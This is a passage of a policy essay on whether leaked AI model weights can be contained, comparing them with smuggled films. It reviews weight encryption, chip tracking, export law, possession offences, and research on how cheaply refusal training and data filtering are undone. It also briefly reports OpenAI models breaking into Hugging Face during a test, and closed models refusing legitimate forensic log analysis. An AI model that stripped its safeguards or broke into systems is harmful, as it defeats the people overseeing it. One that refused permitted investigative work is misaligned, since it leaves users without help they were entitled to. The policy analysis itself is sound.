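Even so, two escapees described small groups, mostly programmers and computer science students, who removed the controls from phones. One guessed that less than 10 per cent of people had tried, and the other thought about 30 per cent of the university students he knew had done it. Some only wanted a different start-up screen or a better resale price. In response, the government closed the route they had used and, in 2020, made it a crime to install software for removing the controls. Williams and Schiess found that newer phones do the signature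 check deeper in the operating system, so it covers the whole handset and not just certain apps.

Imported video players still lack the check, so even a government that controls phone sales, the mobile network and the police hasn't extended it to every device in the country.

### Weights that open only on approved machines

The Woolim's controls are built into the machine, so they work even against a film the government has never seen. An AI developer doesn't control other people's machines, but it can encrypt its own weight files.

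To run encrypted weights, a server sends the developer a signed report on its chips and software. The developer's system checks this report and releases the decryption key only to servers on an approved list. The chips then decrypt the weights inside protected memory, which is meant to be unreadable even to the server's administrator. NVIDIA calls this kind of protection confidential computing and has offered it since its H100 chips. RAND recommended it for weights in use in a 2024 study. AI companies have published little about how many copies of their weights are protected this way.

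Encrypting the weights so that only approved machines can decrypt them would stop a technician who copies the files from a storage system, or a spy who intercepts them on the way to a data centre. Either would have a terabyte of useless data. It wouldn't stop an employee who can add a machine to the approved list, or a hacker who gets the weights out after decryption. Someone who physically possesses an approved server may also be able to attack the chips directly. Once a single readable copy exists, it will run on any suitable machine, just as a film will play anywhere after one person has broken its copy protection.

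Ordinary users would hardly notice the encryption, and it could improve their privacy by hiding their conversations from data-centre staff. The developer faces most of the drawbacks. It can use only machines with the right chips, it may lose some speed, and a fault in the system that hands out keys could stop the whole service.

The closest equivalent to the Woolim would be an AI chip that runs only approved models. No major chipmaker sells one. Somebody would have to approve every model that a student, company or hobbyist trains, including the millions on Hugging Face. Each quantised version would need its own approval, because quantising a model changes its hash. The chips people already own would still run any model.

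### Chips that show where they are

A more modest idea is to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in key and sends it back. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has a licence to sell a chip to a company in Malaysia, and the trusted server is in Singapore. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A dishonest owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The owner can also disconnect the chip so that it stops replying, which would look suspicious but wouldn't stop the chip from working.

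Engineers have demonstrated location checks of this kind on H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). A bill in the US Congress would require them for exported chips. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, exporters would have 180 days to equip the chips the bill covers, and would have to tell the Commerce Department if one turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. The bill was still a proposal in July 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that it was about to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

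The arguments over the drawbacks of these features come mostly from organisations with a stake in the outcome. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, calls the features "complex, costly, and unproven" and warns that they could damage trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same article reports that NVIDIA has developed technology that could meet some of the requirements. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says the checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A measured delay reveals much less than a log of what the chip is computing, but a buyer abroad might reasonably worry that a later law would require chips to reveal more.

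A chip could also require a signed licence that expires, and stop or slow down unless the licence is renewed. This would make a location check enforceable, because a chip that stopped reporting its location would eventually become useless. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off a hospital's or a foreign government's computers, and a fault could do so by accident. For AI chips, this is still a proposal.

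Neither control shows which model a chip is running. They could stop a government or company that has to rely on smuggled chips from running leaked weights, but a criminal with a legally bought server in a permitted country would pass every check.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so chip smuggling gives some idea of how well hardware limits hold. Smugglers usually declare that the chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them on to China, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. (GeoComply sells location checks, so it benefits if Congress requires them.) The exporter usually cannot find out where the chips ended up.

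New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* mentions Justice Department cases over billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Those are charges, and the total amount of smuggling is unknown. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, and one of its sponsors said China was still getting chips this way (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

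Chips should be easier to control than films. Smugglers can't copy a chip as they can a film, so every seizure permanently reduces their supply. Only a few companies manufacture chips, so this should be the easiest offline trade to stop at the source. Even so, billions of dollars' worth of chips may have got past the controls.

Whether that matters depends on how many chips someone needs. If smugglers tried to move $1 billion worth of servers at $500,000 each, and the authorities caught 99 per cent, 20 servers would get through. Those would be of little use to a country that wants to train frontier models, but each could run a leaked model as large as Kimi K3. If each can serve about 1,450 people, as in the earlier calculation, the 20 could serve about 29,000.

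A buyer may not need to smuggle chips to use them. The engineers who carried hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 used chips that stayed in a Malaysian data centre, so a location check would have found the chips where they were supposed to be. Hardware restrictions can therefore limit how widely an adversary uses a leaked model, but they probably can't keep a determined government from running it at all.

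### Identity checks at cloud companies

Most people who get the weights of a frontier model would have to rent a server to run it. A cloud company can ask for identity papers or company records before it rents out powerful chips, and check the names against lists of banned customers. Cloud companies already do some of this for billing and sanctions, though a small account may need little more than an email address and a payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

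Such checks would mostly stop people who don't want to attach their name to stolen weights, such as a curious downloader or a small-time criminal. A spy agency can get around them by setting up a convincing front company, and anyone can look for a provider in a country with looser rules. The checks would also burden everyone who rents computers. Students and small companies would have to hand over documents that the provider could lose in a data breach, and people without accepted papers would lose access.

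An identity check also doesn't show what the customer is running. To find a leaked model, the provider would have to search customers' private data on rented machines for files that match a fingerprint from the developer. Confidential computing makes this harder, because the protected memory that hides a developer's weights from the provider would also hide a thief's copy.

### Refusal training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training is stored in the weights, so a leaked model might still refuse such requests on a machine that doesn't block them. But anyone who holds the weights can change them, which is roughly like having full control of the software on your own Woolim.

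*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive nine kinds of tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, making 40 attempts for each combination of model and method. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It excluded versions that lost more than a tenth of their score on a general-knowledge test, because a broken model poses little threat even if it agrees to everything.

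All 21 models failed, each with a worst score above 0.74, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of the five did somewhat better than the original, but its score on the general-knowledge test had fallen from about 45 per cent to 18 even before the attack. In a smaller test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, so size doesn't seem to help.

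Some defences did work against a deliberately weakened attack, in the best case cutting the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A real attacker has no reason to weaken the attack, but these defences might still help when someone removes safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless further training could make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think the realistic aim is to make undoing them sufficiently burdensome.

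### How many models have lost their safeguards

People already publish altered models in large numbers. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* counted the new models on Hugging Face each month that their publishers had labelled as free of safeguards. The count rose from 75 in July 2025 to a monthly high of 822 in April 2026.

By July 2026 the total had passed 6,000. According to ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), these models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown, which sells security software, relied on labels such as "uncensored" and did not report testing each model. The download count also doesn't show how many people used the models, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

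An earlier academic count was higher. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored, traced which models people had built from which, and identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. The researchers checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. But the most downloaded example was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral published without any moderation. So the count includes models that never had safeguards as well as models that lost them, and the lower ThreatDown total a year later doesn't mean the number fell.

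Neither count measures how capable the altered models are. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that removing refusals can damage a model's performance, especially at frontier scale. Still, judging by these numbers, if a popular model leaked, somebody would probably soon post a version that doesn't refuse.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so developers can remove dangerous material from the training data instead of training the finished model to withhold it. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the full dataset, and others on data without biology texts that might help someone make a weapon.

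A program searched every document for listed keywords, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on general knowledge.

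The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles made no difference to the filtered models but quickly undid the added safeguards.

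Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer using the summary of a particular scientific paper, and the filtered models also did well when given the summary. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped in this case, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and hadn't been trained as chatbots, and that the questions covered relatively harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

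Three later experiments tested how far filtering can go. In one of them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

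That doesn't mean it takes 7,000 times the effort to put the knowledge back. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that effort directly in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data and, for some models, added a second defence. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before it could predict such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

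| Defence | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, suppression made relearning about 20 times as much work as removing documents alone did. That is still very little text. 100,000 tokens is about one novel and 2 million is about 20 novels, while the model originally trained on about 20 billion tokens. However, a model that predicts articles well doesn't necessarily give good medical answers. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the one with only documents removed, even after much longer retraining.

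Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, looked at the cost of exploiting the same weakness. They trained models on proteins instead of words, leaving out proteins from viruses. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at everything else. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost only $47 to $79 in computing time even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100.

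That estimate assumes the attacker already has the right data, and getting it could be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology texts they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and that dangerous material could be harder to collect. So filtering may work best against people who lack both the knowledge and the means to find it. A state weapons programme has its own experts and documents, though it also needs the model's help less. Where the missing material is already in a public database, as the virus proteins were, getting it is hardly an obstacle.

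Casper and colleagues review evidence that filtering works for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt at filtering for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering could limit harmful skills closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A developer that wants its model to find and fix software flaws can't easily keep it from learning how people exploit them.

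### Decisions before the leak

A developer can't add any of these limits to a copy that somebody else already has. Encryption has to be in place before the theft. Refusal training protects only the versions that have had it, which may not include the one a thief takes. Filtering covers every version from the training run, but the developer has to choose what to remove before training starts, possibly months before anyone knows how capable the model will be. If the filter misses something important, the surest remedy is to retrain the model.

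Developers may also choose not to filter their best models because they want the dangerous knowledge for their own research or for customers such as vaccine laboratories. Maiwald and colleagues describe one possible compromise, a training method that concentrates the knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer can then remove that part before release and keep the full version for trusted users. But a serious thief would want the full version, so the developer would have to guard it as closely as ever.

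Cloud companies could still tighten their identity checks after a leak. Searching customers' rented machines for the stolen model would be a much bigger step, and most providers would probably want a clear legal duty to do so first.

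## Laws against exporting, sharing or possessing model weights

A government could legally require cloud companies to look for a stolen model, and it could also punish people for what they do with the weights. It has to choose which acts to forbid, because each of those below leaves evidence in a different place.

| Act | Example | Where investigators might find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An employee sends the weights to a buyer abroad | Network logs, messages, a search at the border |
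| Publication | Someone posts the weights on a website or shares them by torrent | The public page, or the sharer's internet address |
| Possession | A hobbyist keeps a copy on a drive at home | Often only on the drive |
| Offering a service | A group sells access to the model | The service's address and its payments |

Hacking and trade secret laws already cover the thief in most countries. New laws would mainly affect people who receive the weights afterwards.

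### A licence to export closed weights

In January 2025 the United States adopted a general control on exporting model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, set it out in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the list of items that can need an export licence. The entry covered the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Sending those weights abroad, even to an ally, would have required a licence or an exemption.

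*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, puts the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. BIS expected to approve licences for 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse most others. A common rule of thumb shows how large a model had to be:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

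A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would reach the threshold after training on about 167 trillion tokens. Investigators who found the file on a drive could count the parameters but not the training tokens, so they would probably need the developer's help to show that the rule applied.

BIS considered smuggling a greater risk with weights than with chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It wanted American companies to store their best models abroad only under strict security. But it exempted open-weight models and put no new limits on foreign customers who used a closed model through an app or API.

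The rule also affected some services. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a warning to cloud companies that help train such a model for a customer based outside the favoured countries. If the customer then exported the weights without a licence, the cloud company might have aided the violation. The warning concerned training, so it wouldn't have covered renting a server to a customer who used it to run a stolen model.

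Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* So no company ever had to comply with the control on weights.

If the rule had survived, it would have reduced the number of foreign data centres from which someone could steal a model. It would also have given prosecutors another charge against an employee who carried the weights on a drive to a buyer overseas. It would have been less useful once the weights were public, because export rules generally exempt software already in wide circulation. A court might have had to decide whether a closed model still counted as closed after a thief had posted it.

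### An export order against a hosted model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two models whose weights hadn't been transferred. It told Anthropic in a confidential letter that the company needed a licence to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Claude Fable 5, its public model, or the more capable Claude Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and that officials had identified weaknesses that might allow misuse. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's citizenship.

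Harvard Law Review sets out several objections to the order. One is that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. The letter didn't explain which military uses the models would enable.

A more basic objection is that answering a prompt may not be an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user sees only answers, not the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

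The government could reply that a chatbot's answers are a release because users can extract the model's abilities from them through distillation. But people can also reconstruct something like the source code from a compiled program, and the rules don't treat showing a compiled program to a foreigner as an export. Both kinds of extraction are slow and difficult, so it is hard to see why the rules should treat a chatbot's answers differently.

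The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model could also count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The letter, however, named the models and not any particular answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, without settling whether answering a prompt is an export. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing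 the model’s return* reports that access began returning on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

These objections would be much weaker if someone had handed over the weights themselves, which Harvard Law Review says would probably be a release. But the letter was a notice to one company. If somebody had already stolen Fable 5, the order would have cut off Anthropic's customers without stopping the thief from running the model. To cover strangers who pass on a leaked model, the government would need a rule that applies to everyone, as ECCN 4E091 would have.

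### The dispute over Kimi K3

Attention turned from exports to publication in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how American officials threatened to act against Chinese AI companies a few days before the planned release. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them.

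An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies wanted to go further and lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and the labs don't all seem to see the problem the same way. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. If he is right, punishing distillation wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing strong models.

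Uren opposed an outright ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because of an incident at Hugging Face that month. OpenAI's models had broken into the company during a test, and Hugging Face needed help analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. The closed models it tried refused to process the attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so no sensitive data had to leave the company, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

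But Uren also expected the supply of powerful open-weight models to shrink. Their safeguards are easy to remove, and Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the frontier. The Chinese government was reportedly considering its own limits on exporting such models. It had promoted open models as a public good, but Uren doubted it would stay comfortable letting anyone download tools for serious hacking.

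None of the threatened American measures would have made it a crime to keep a copy of K3. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology. Sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with Moonshot, but the law behind most sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech has argued that the term covers AI models. The chip-tracking bill in Congress concerns the location of exported chips, so it wouldn't affect weights already in circulation.

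Moonshot published K3's weights anyway. In November, more than three months after the threats, the American company Hugging Face was still distributing Moonshot's models.

### Britain's possession offence

Britain has gone further with a narrow class of AI models. Some offenders train ordinary image models on abuse material, or on pictures of a particular child, to make child sexual abuse images, and they also sell the altered models. The law already banned the images but not the models.

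Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating such images. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers a file of weights on a drive as well as a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

A person who received the model without asking for it has a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who didn't know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. The accused has to prove either defence. A website that stores a user's file isn't liable if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. This gives the website much the same reason to remove the file as a copyright notice does.

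The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. Section 72 was not among them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself lets a minister decide when that section takes effect, and the official text still marked it as not in force on 28 July, so nobody could have been prosecuted under it by then.

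This offence would be hard to extend to a leaked frontier model because it depends on what the model was made for. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. A stolen general-purpose model can be used for ordinary tasks such as correcting homework as well as for writing malware. A law against possessing one would need to name the model or define it by its origin, and then specify whether it covers quantised, merged and distilled versions. Someone could download a renamed file from a forum without knowing that it came from a stolen model.

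### Finding a file on a private drive

To enforce a possession law, police need a reason to suspect someone, the power to examine the drive and a way to recognise the file. The same British Act gives border officers a new power to require a traveller to unlock a device for examination if they reasonably suspect it holds child sexual abuse material. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and officers can then seize the device and copy everything on it.

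A scan takes about 15 seconds and looks for files already in a police database. In trials, over 80 per cent of the people asked agreed to a search. Of the 44 devices officers examined, 70 per cent produced useful intelligence, according to the factsheet. The officers may have picked people they already had reason to suspect, so this figure doesn't show what they would find among ordinary travellers. The scan also can't recognise abuse material that police have never seen.

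A scan for leaked weights would have a similar weakness. Hashing all of K3 takes 26 minutes on a drive that reads 1 gigabyte per second, though checking only the first gigabyte takes a second. Either check would catch a courier with an unaltered, unencrypted copy, but for a quantised copy officers would need a fingerprint test, which takes longer.

Border searches also miss drives that stay at home. Suppose 10,000 people in a country with 28 million households have a copy, each in a different home. Police searching homes at random would find one copy per 2,800 homes on average. At 1,000 homes a day, they would find a copy about every three days and need 77 years to visit every home. In practice they would rely on tips, payment records and the internet addresses of people sharing torrents. Those leads would mainly lead them to people who share or buy copies online, and much less often to someone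 who got a drive from a friend.

North Korea's home searches and harsh penalties under its 2020 law drove the trade in smuggled films out of open markets but didn't end it. Cuba ended SNET as an independent network with a law aimed at shared equipment, without searching for files. Such a law needs far fewer searches than one that targets everyone who holds a copy.

### Whom criminal penalties would deter

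Criminal liability is most likely to work against businesses. The British offence can also apply to a company's directors and managers if they consented to the crime or knowingly let it happen. A cloud company with thousands of legitimate customers is unlikely to risk prosecution for the rent on one server. Closing a service with 1,450 users could affect as many people as finding 1,450 private copies, each used only by its owner.

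Public hosts have similar reasons to obey. A clear offence would let a site remove leaked weights without first working out whether anyone owns the copyright. One argument for punishing possession itself is that police could arrest someone with stolen weights before that person sells them, without having to prove they planned a sale. This would be most useful in the first days of a leak, when few copies exist.

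A possession ban makes every holder a suspect, including people who pose little danger. To find them, police would have to search private computers that also contain family photographs, medical records and business secrets. American courts might also limit such a law. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a possession charge against a defendant who had used AI to make sexual images of children.

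A federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse images at home if they don't show a real child, according to *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) by PACT, a group that campaigns against child exploitation. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling narrow and says its constitutional basis has no real British counterpart. A court could easily treat model weights differently, because the ruling concerned images and a stolen model is also somebody's trade secret. But the case shows that an American law against private possession can fail even when hardly anyone defends the material.

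A ban on possession would also make work harder for independent researchers, who might want to test what a leaked model can do and how easily people can remove its safeguards. The British Act lets a minister authorise organisations to hold the banned image generators for testing, but a similar scheme for leaked weights could leave researchers waiting for permission while criminals were already using the model. People who found a copy might also hesitate to report it if that meant admitting they had downloaded it.

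A national law has little effect on foreigners abroad. The British offence covers British citizens and companies overseas, but not a foreign group that runs a stolen model from its own country. That group could still sell access to customers in Britain.

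## Whether the comparison between smuggled media and model weights holds

Every measure against a leak misses some copies. It is tempting to conclude that containment is hopeless, and the history of smuggled films seems to prove it. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People can copy and carry the file cheaply.
2. Enough people want to pass it on.
3. Determined states have failed to stop comparable files.
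4. Weights resemble films in the respects that kept the films circulating.
5. Therefore, nobody can contain leaked weights.

### Cheap copies of an expensive tool

Model weights are cheap to copy, and would be even for a model ten times the size of Kimi K3. They are harder to use than smuggled films, because anyone who receives a film can watch it, but few people own a server that can run a model as large as Kimi K3. Most copies of its weights would therefore sit unused. Cheap copying still matters, because the expense of running a model doesn't make the file any harder to move, and a group with one suitable server can sell access to thousands of customers who never need a copy.

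### Many viewers, few operators

The argument is weaker on demand. Millions of people want a new episode of a popular series, but hardly any of them could use a frontier model's weights. If someone offers the episode to 20 friends and half of them want it, that person passes on ten copies. If the file is instead a model that only one person in 1,000 could run, the average is 0.02 copies, and by the branching calculation the chain would almost always end with the first holder, even without police action.

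This applies to friends who swap drives. Online, the same level of interest spreads a model much further, because if a million people see a download link, about 1,000 of them could run the model. Some people also save models they can't run yet.

A more serious reply is that one capable adversary may be enough to do serious harm. A censor worries about mass audiences because one person watching a drama at home does the state little harm, but one person with a frontier model can do a lot. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the Firefox browser, which about 200 million people use. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing per release. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so this wasn't a leak, but the result shows how little an attacker might have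 to spend once the weights are available.

If one buyer is enough to cause serious harm, though, smuggled films are a poor precedent. A spy agency that buys a drive of model weights from an employee needs no shops, couriers or trusted friends, and stopping the sale falls to counter-espionage. We can learn very little from the Cuban and North Korean networks about how often counter-espionage stops such sales.

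Demand also affects what a thief does with stolen weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that attackers wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the GPUs and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows an exception for a model that wasn't previously on sale and performs unusually well for its price. A criminal group might also find customers by removing the model's refusals, but it would compete with thousands of free, altered open-weight models. So a stolen copy of an unreleased model could attract many more customers than a stolen copy of one already on sale.

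### What the censors' failures show

Whether determined states failed to stop smuggled media depends on what they were trying to do. Cuba mostly tolerated its weekly package, so the package's survival is weak evidence about determined suppression. North Korea did try to suppress foreign films, and it made them scarcer and pushed the trade out of open markets. It failed only in that copies remain. That supports the conclusion that nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of a leaked model, but a government might still be able to keep the model from most people for a while.

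The way these cases came to be known is also a problem, because researchers study networks that lasted long enough to attract attention. Dye and colleagues could interview Havana's sellers because the package had been running for years. Much of what outsiders know about North Korea comes from people who escaped, and if the police broke up a circle of friends after its first film, there may be nobody abroad to describe it.

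This is selection bias, and it can lead researchers to greatly overestimate how often networks survive. Suppose people start 100 networks. The police break up 80 of them within weeks, before any outsider hears of them, and 15 of the other 20 are still running ten years later. A researcher who knows only about those 20 will put the survival rate at 75 per cent, when it was 15 per cent. Some networks would disappear even without the police, since a new chain of copies often dies out by chance.

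Nobody knows how many smuggling networks failed or survived. Police records might help if a government opened them, because they would include networks that failed early. The most secretive networks may have survived without anyone writing about them, which could partly offset the bias toward survivors in written accounts.

The difference between a survival rate of 15 per cent and one of 75 per cent matters a great deal to a developer who has just discovered a leak and needs to know whether a quick response is worth the effort. Someone who wants certainty could fairly disregard the rate, because a single surviving network proves that suppression can fail.

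The record of leaked models has similar gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. People with authorised access leaked Meta's LLaMA and the Mistral model, which is presumably why the report doesn't count them as thefts. Outsiders know about those two leaks because somebody posted the files. A company that catches an employee taking weights out on a drive has little reason to announce it, and a spy agency that gets the weights has even less. The known cases therefore can't show how often companies stop leaks early or how often thieves succeed unnoticed.

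### A film keeps its value, and a model is overtaken

The claim that weights resemble films is the least convincing of the four premises, because the two age differently. People can enjoy a romance series from 2010 as much now as when it came out, but a model from last year has to compete with newer ones, many of them free. An August 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that pace continues, someone who needs stolen weights and an expensive server today could get similar results next year from a legal download and a gaming computer.

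Leaked model weights don't have to be contained for as long as smuggled media. North Korea has to suppress a smuggled drama for as long as anyone wants to watch it, while the developer of a leaked model has to contain it only until people can download an equally good one. After that, most people have no reason to look for the stolen copy.

But an overtaken model can still do everything it could do before. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, the best models of the moment, from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Training a frontier model always takes enormous resources, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An attacker doesn't need the best model if an old one is good enough.

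As a leaked model ages, the leak itself adds less danger, but the total danger may keep growing as equivalent models spread. An old model becomes less useful to attackers once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find, but a hospital that never updates its computers remains exposed to models of any age.

### How many days a delay is worth

If a leaked model matters only until there is an open equivalent, a developer can estimate how much time there is to gain. For a closed model that is already on sale:

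longest useful delay = lag of open-weight models − time since the model's release when it leaks

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

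The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The table uses the middle of that range.

| Lag of open-weight models | Leak on release day | Leak after 30 days | Leak after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (K3.1 Pro at launch) | 64 days | 34 days | None |
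| 93 days (overall, 3 December) | 93 days | 63 days | 3 days |
| 198 days (cybersecurity) | 198 days | 168 days | 108 days |

These are upper limits, because they assume that containment works perfectly until the open equivalent arrives. If hosting sites and cloud companies can hold the leak back for only 40 days, the developer gains at most 40 days. The limits also apply only to people who would settle for the open equivalent. An intelligence service that wants to study Anthropic's model for weaknesses could not use an open equivalent instead.

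People who mainly want a model that doesn't refuse would probably settle for an open-weight model with its safeguards bypassed instead of leaked weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other tests of open-weight models have produced similar results.

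Estimates of the lag vary with the test. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and its seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

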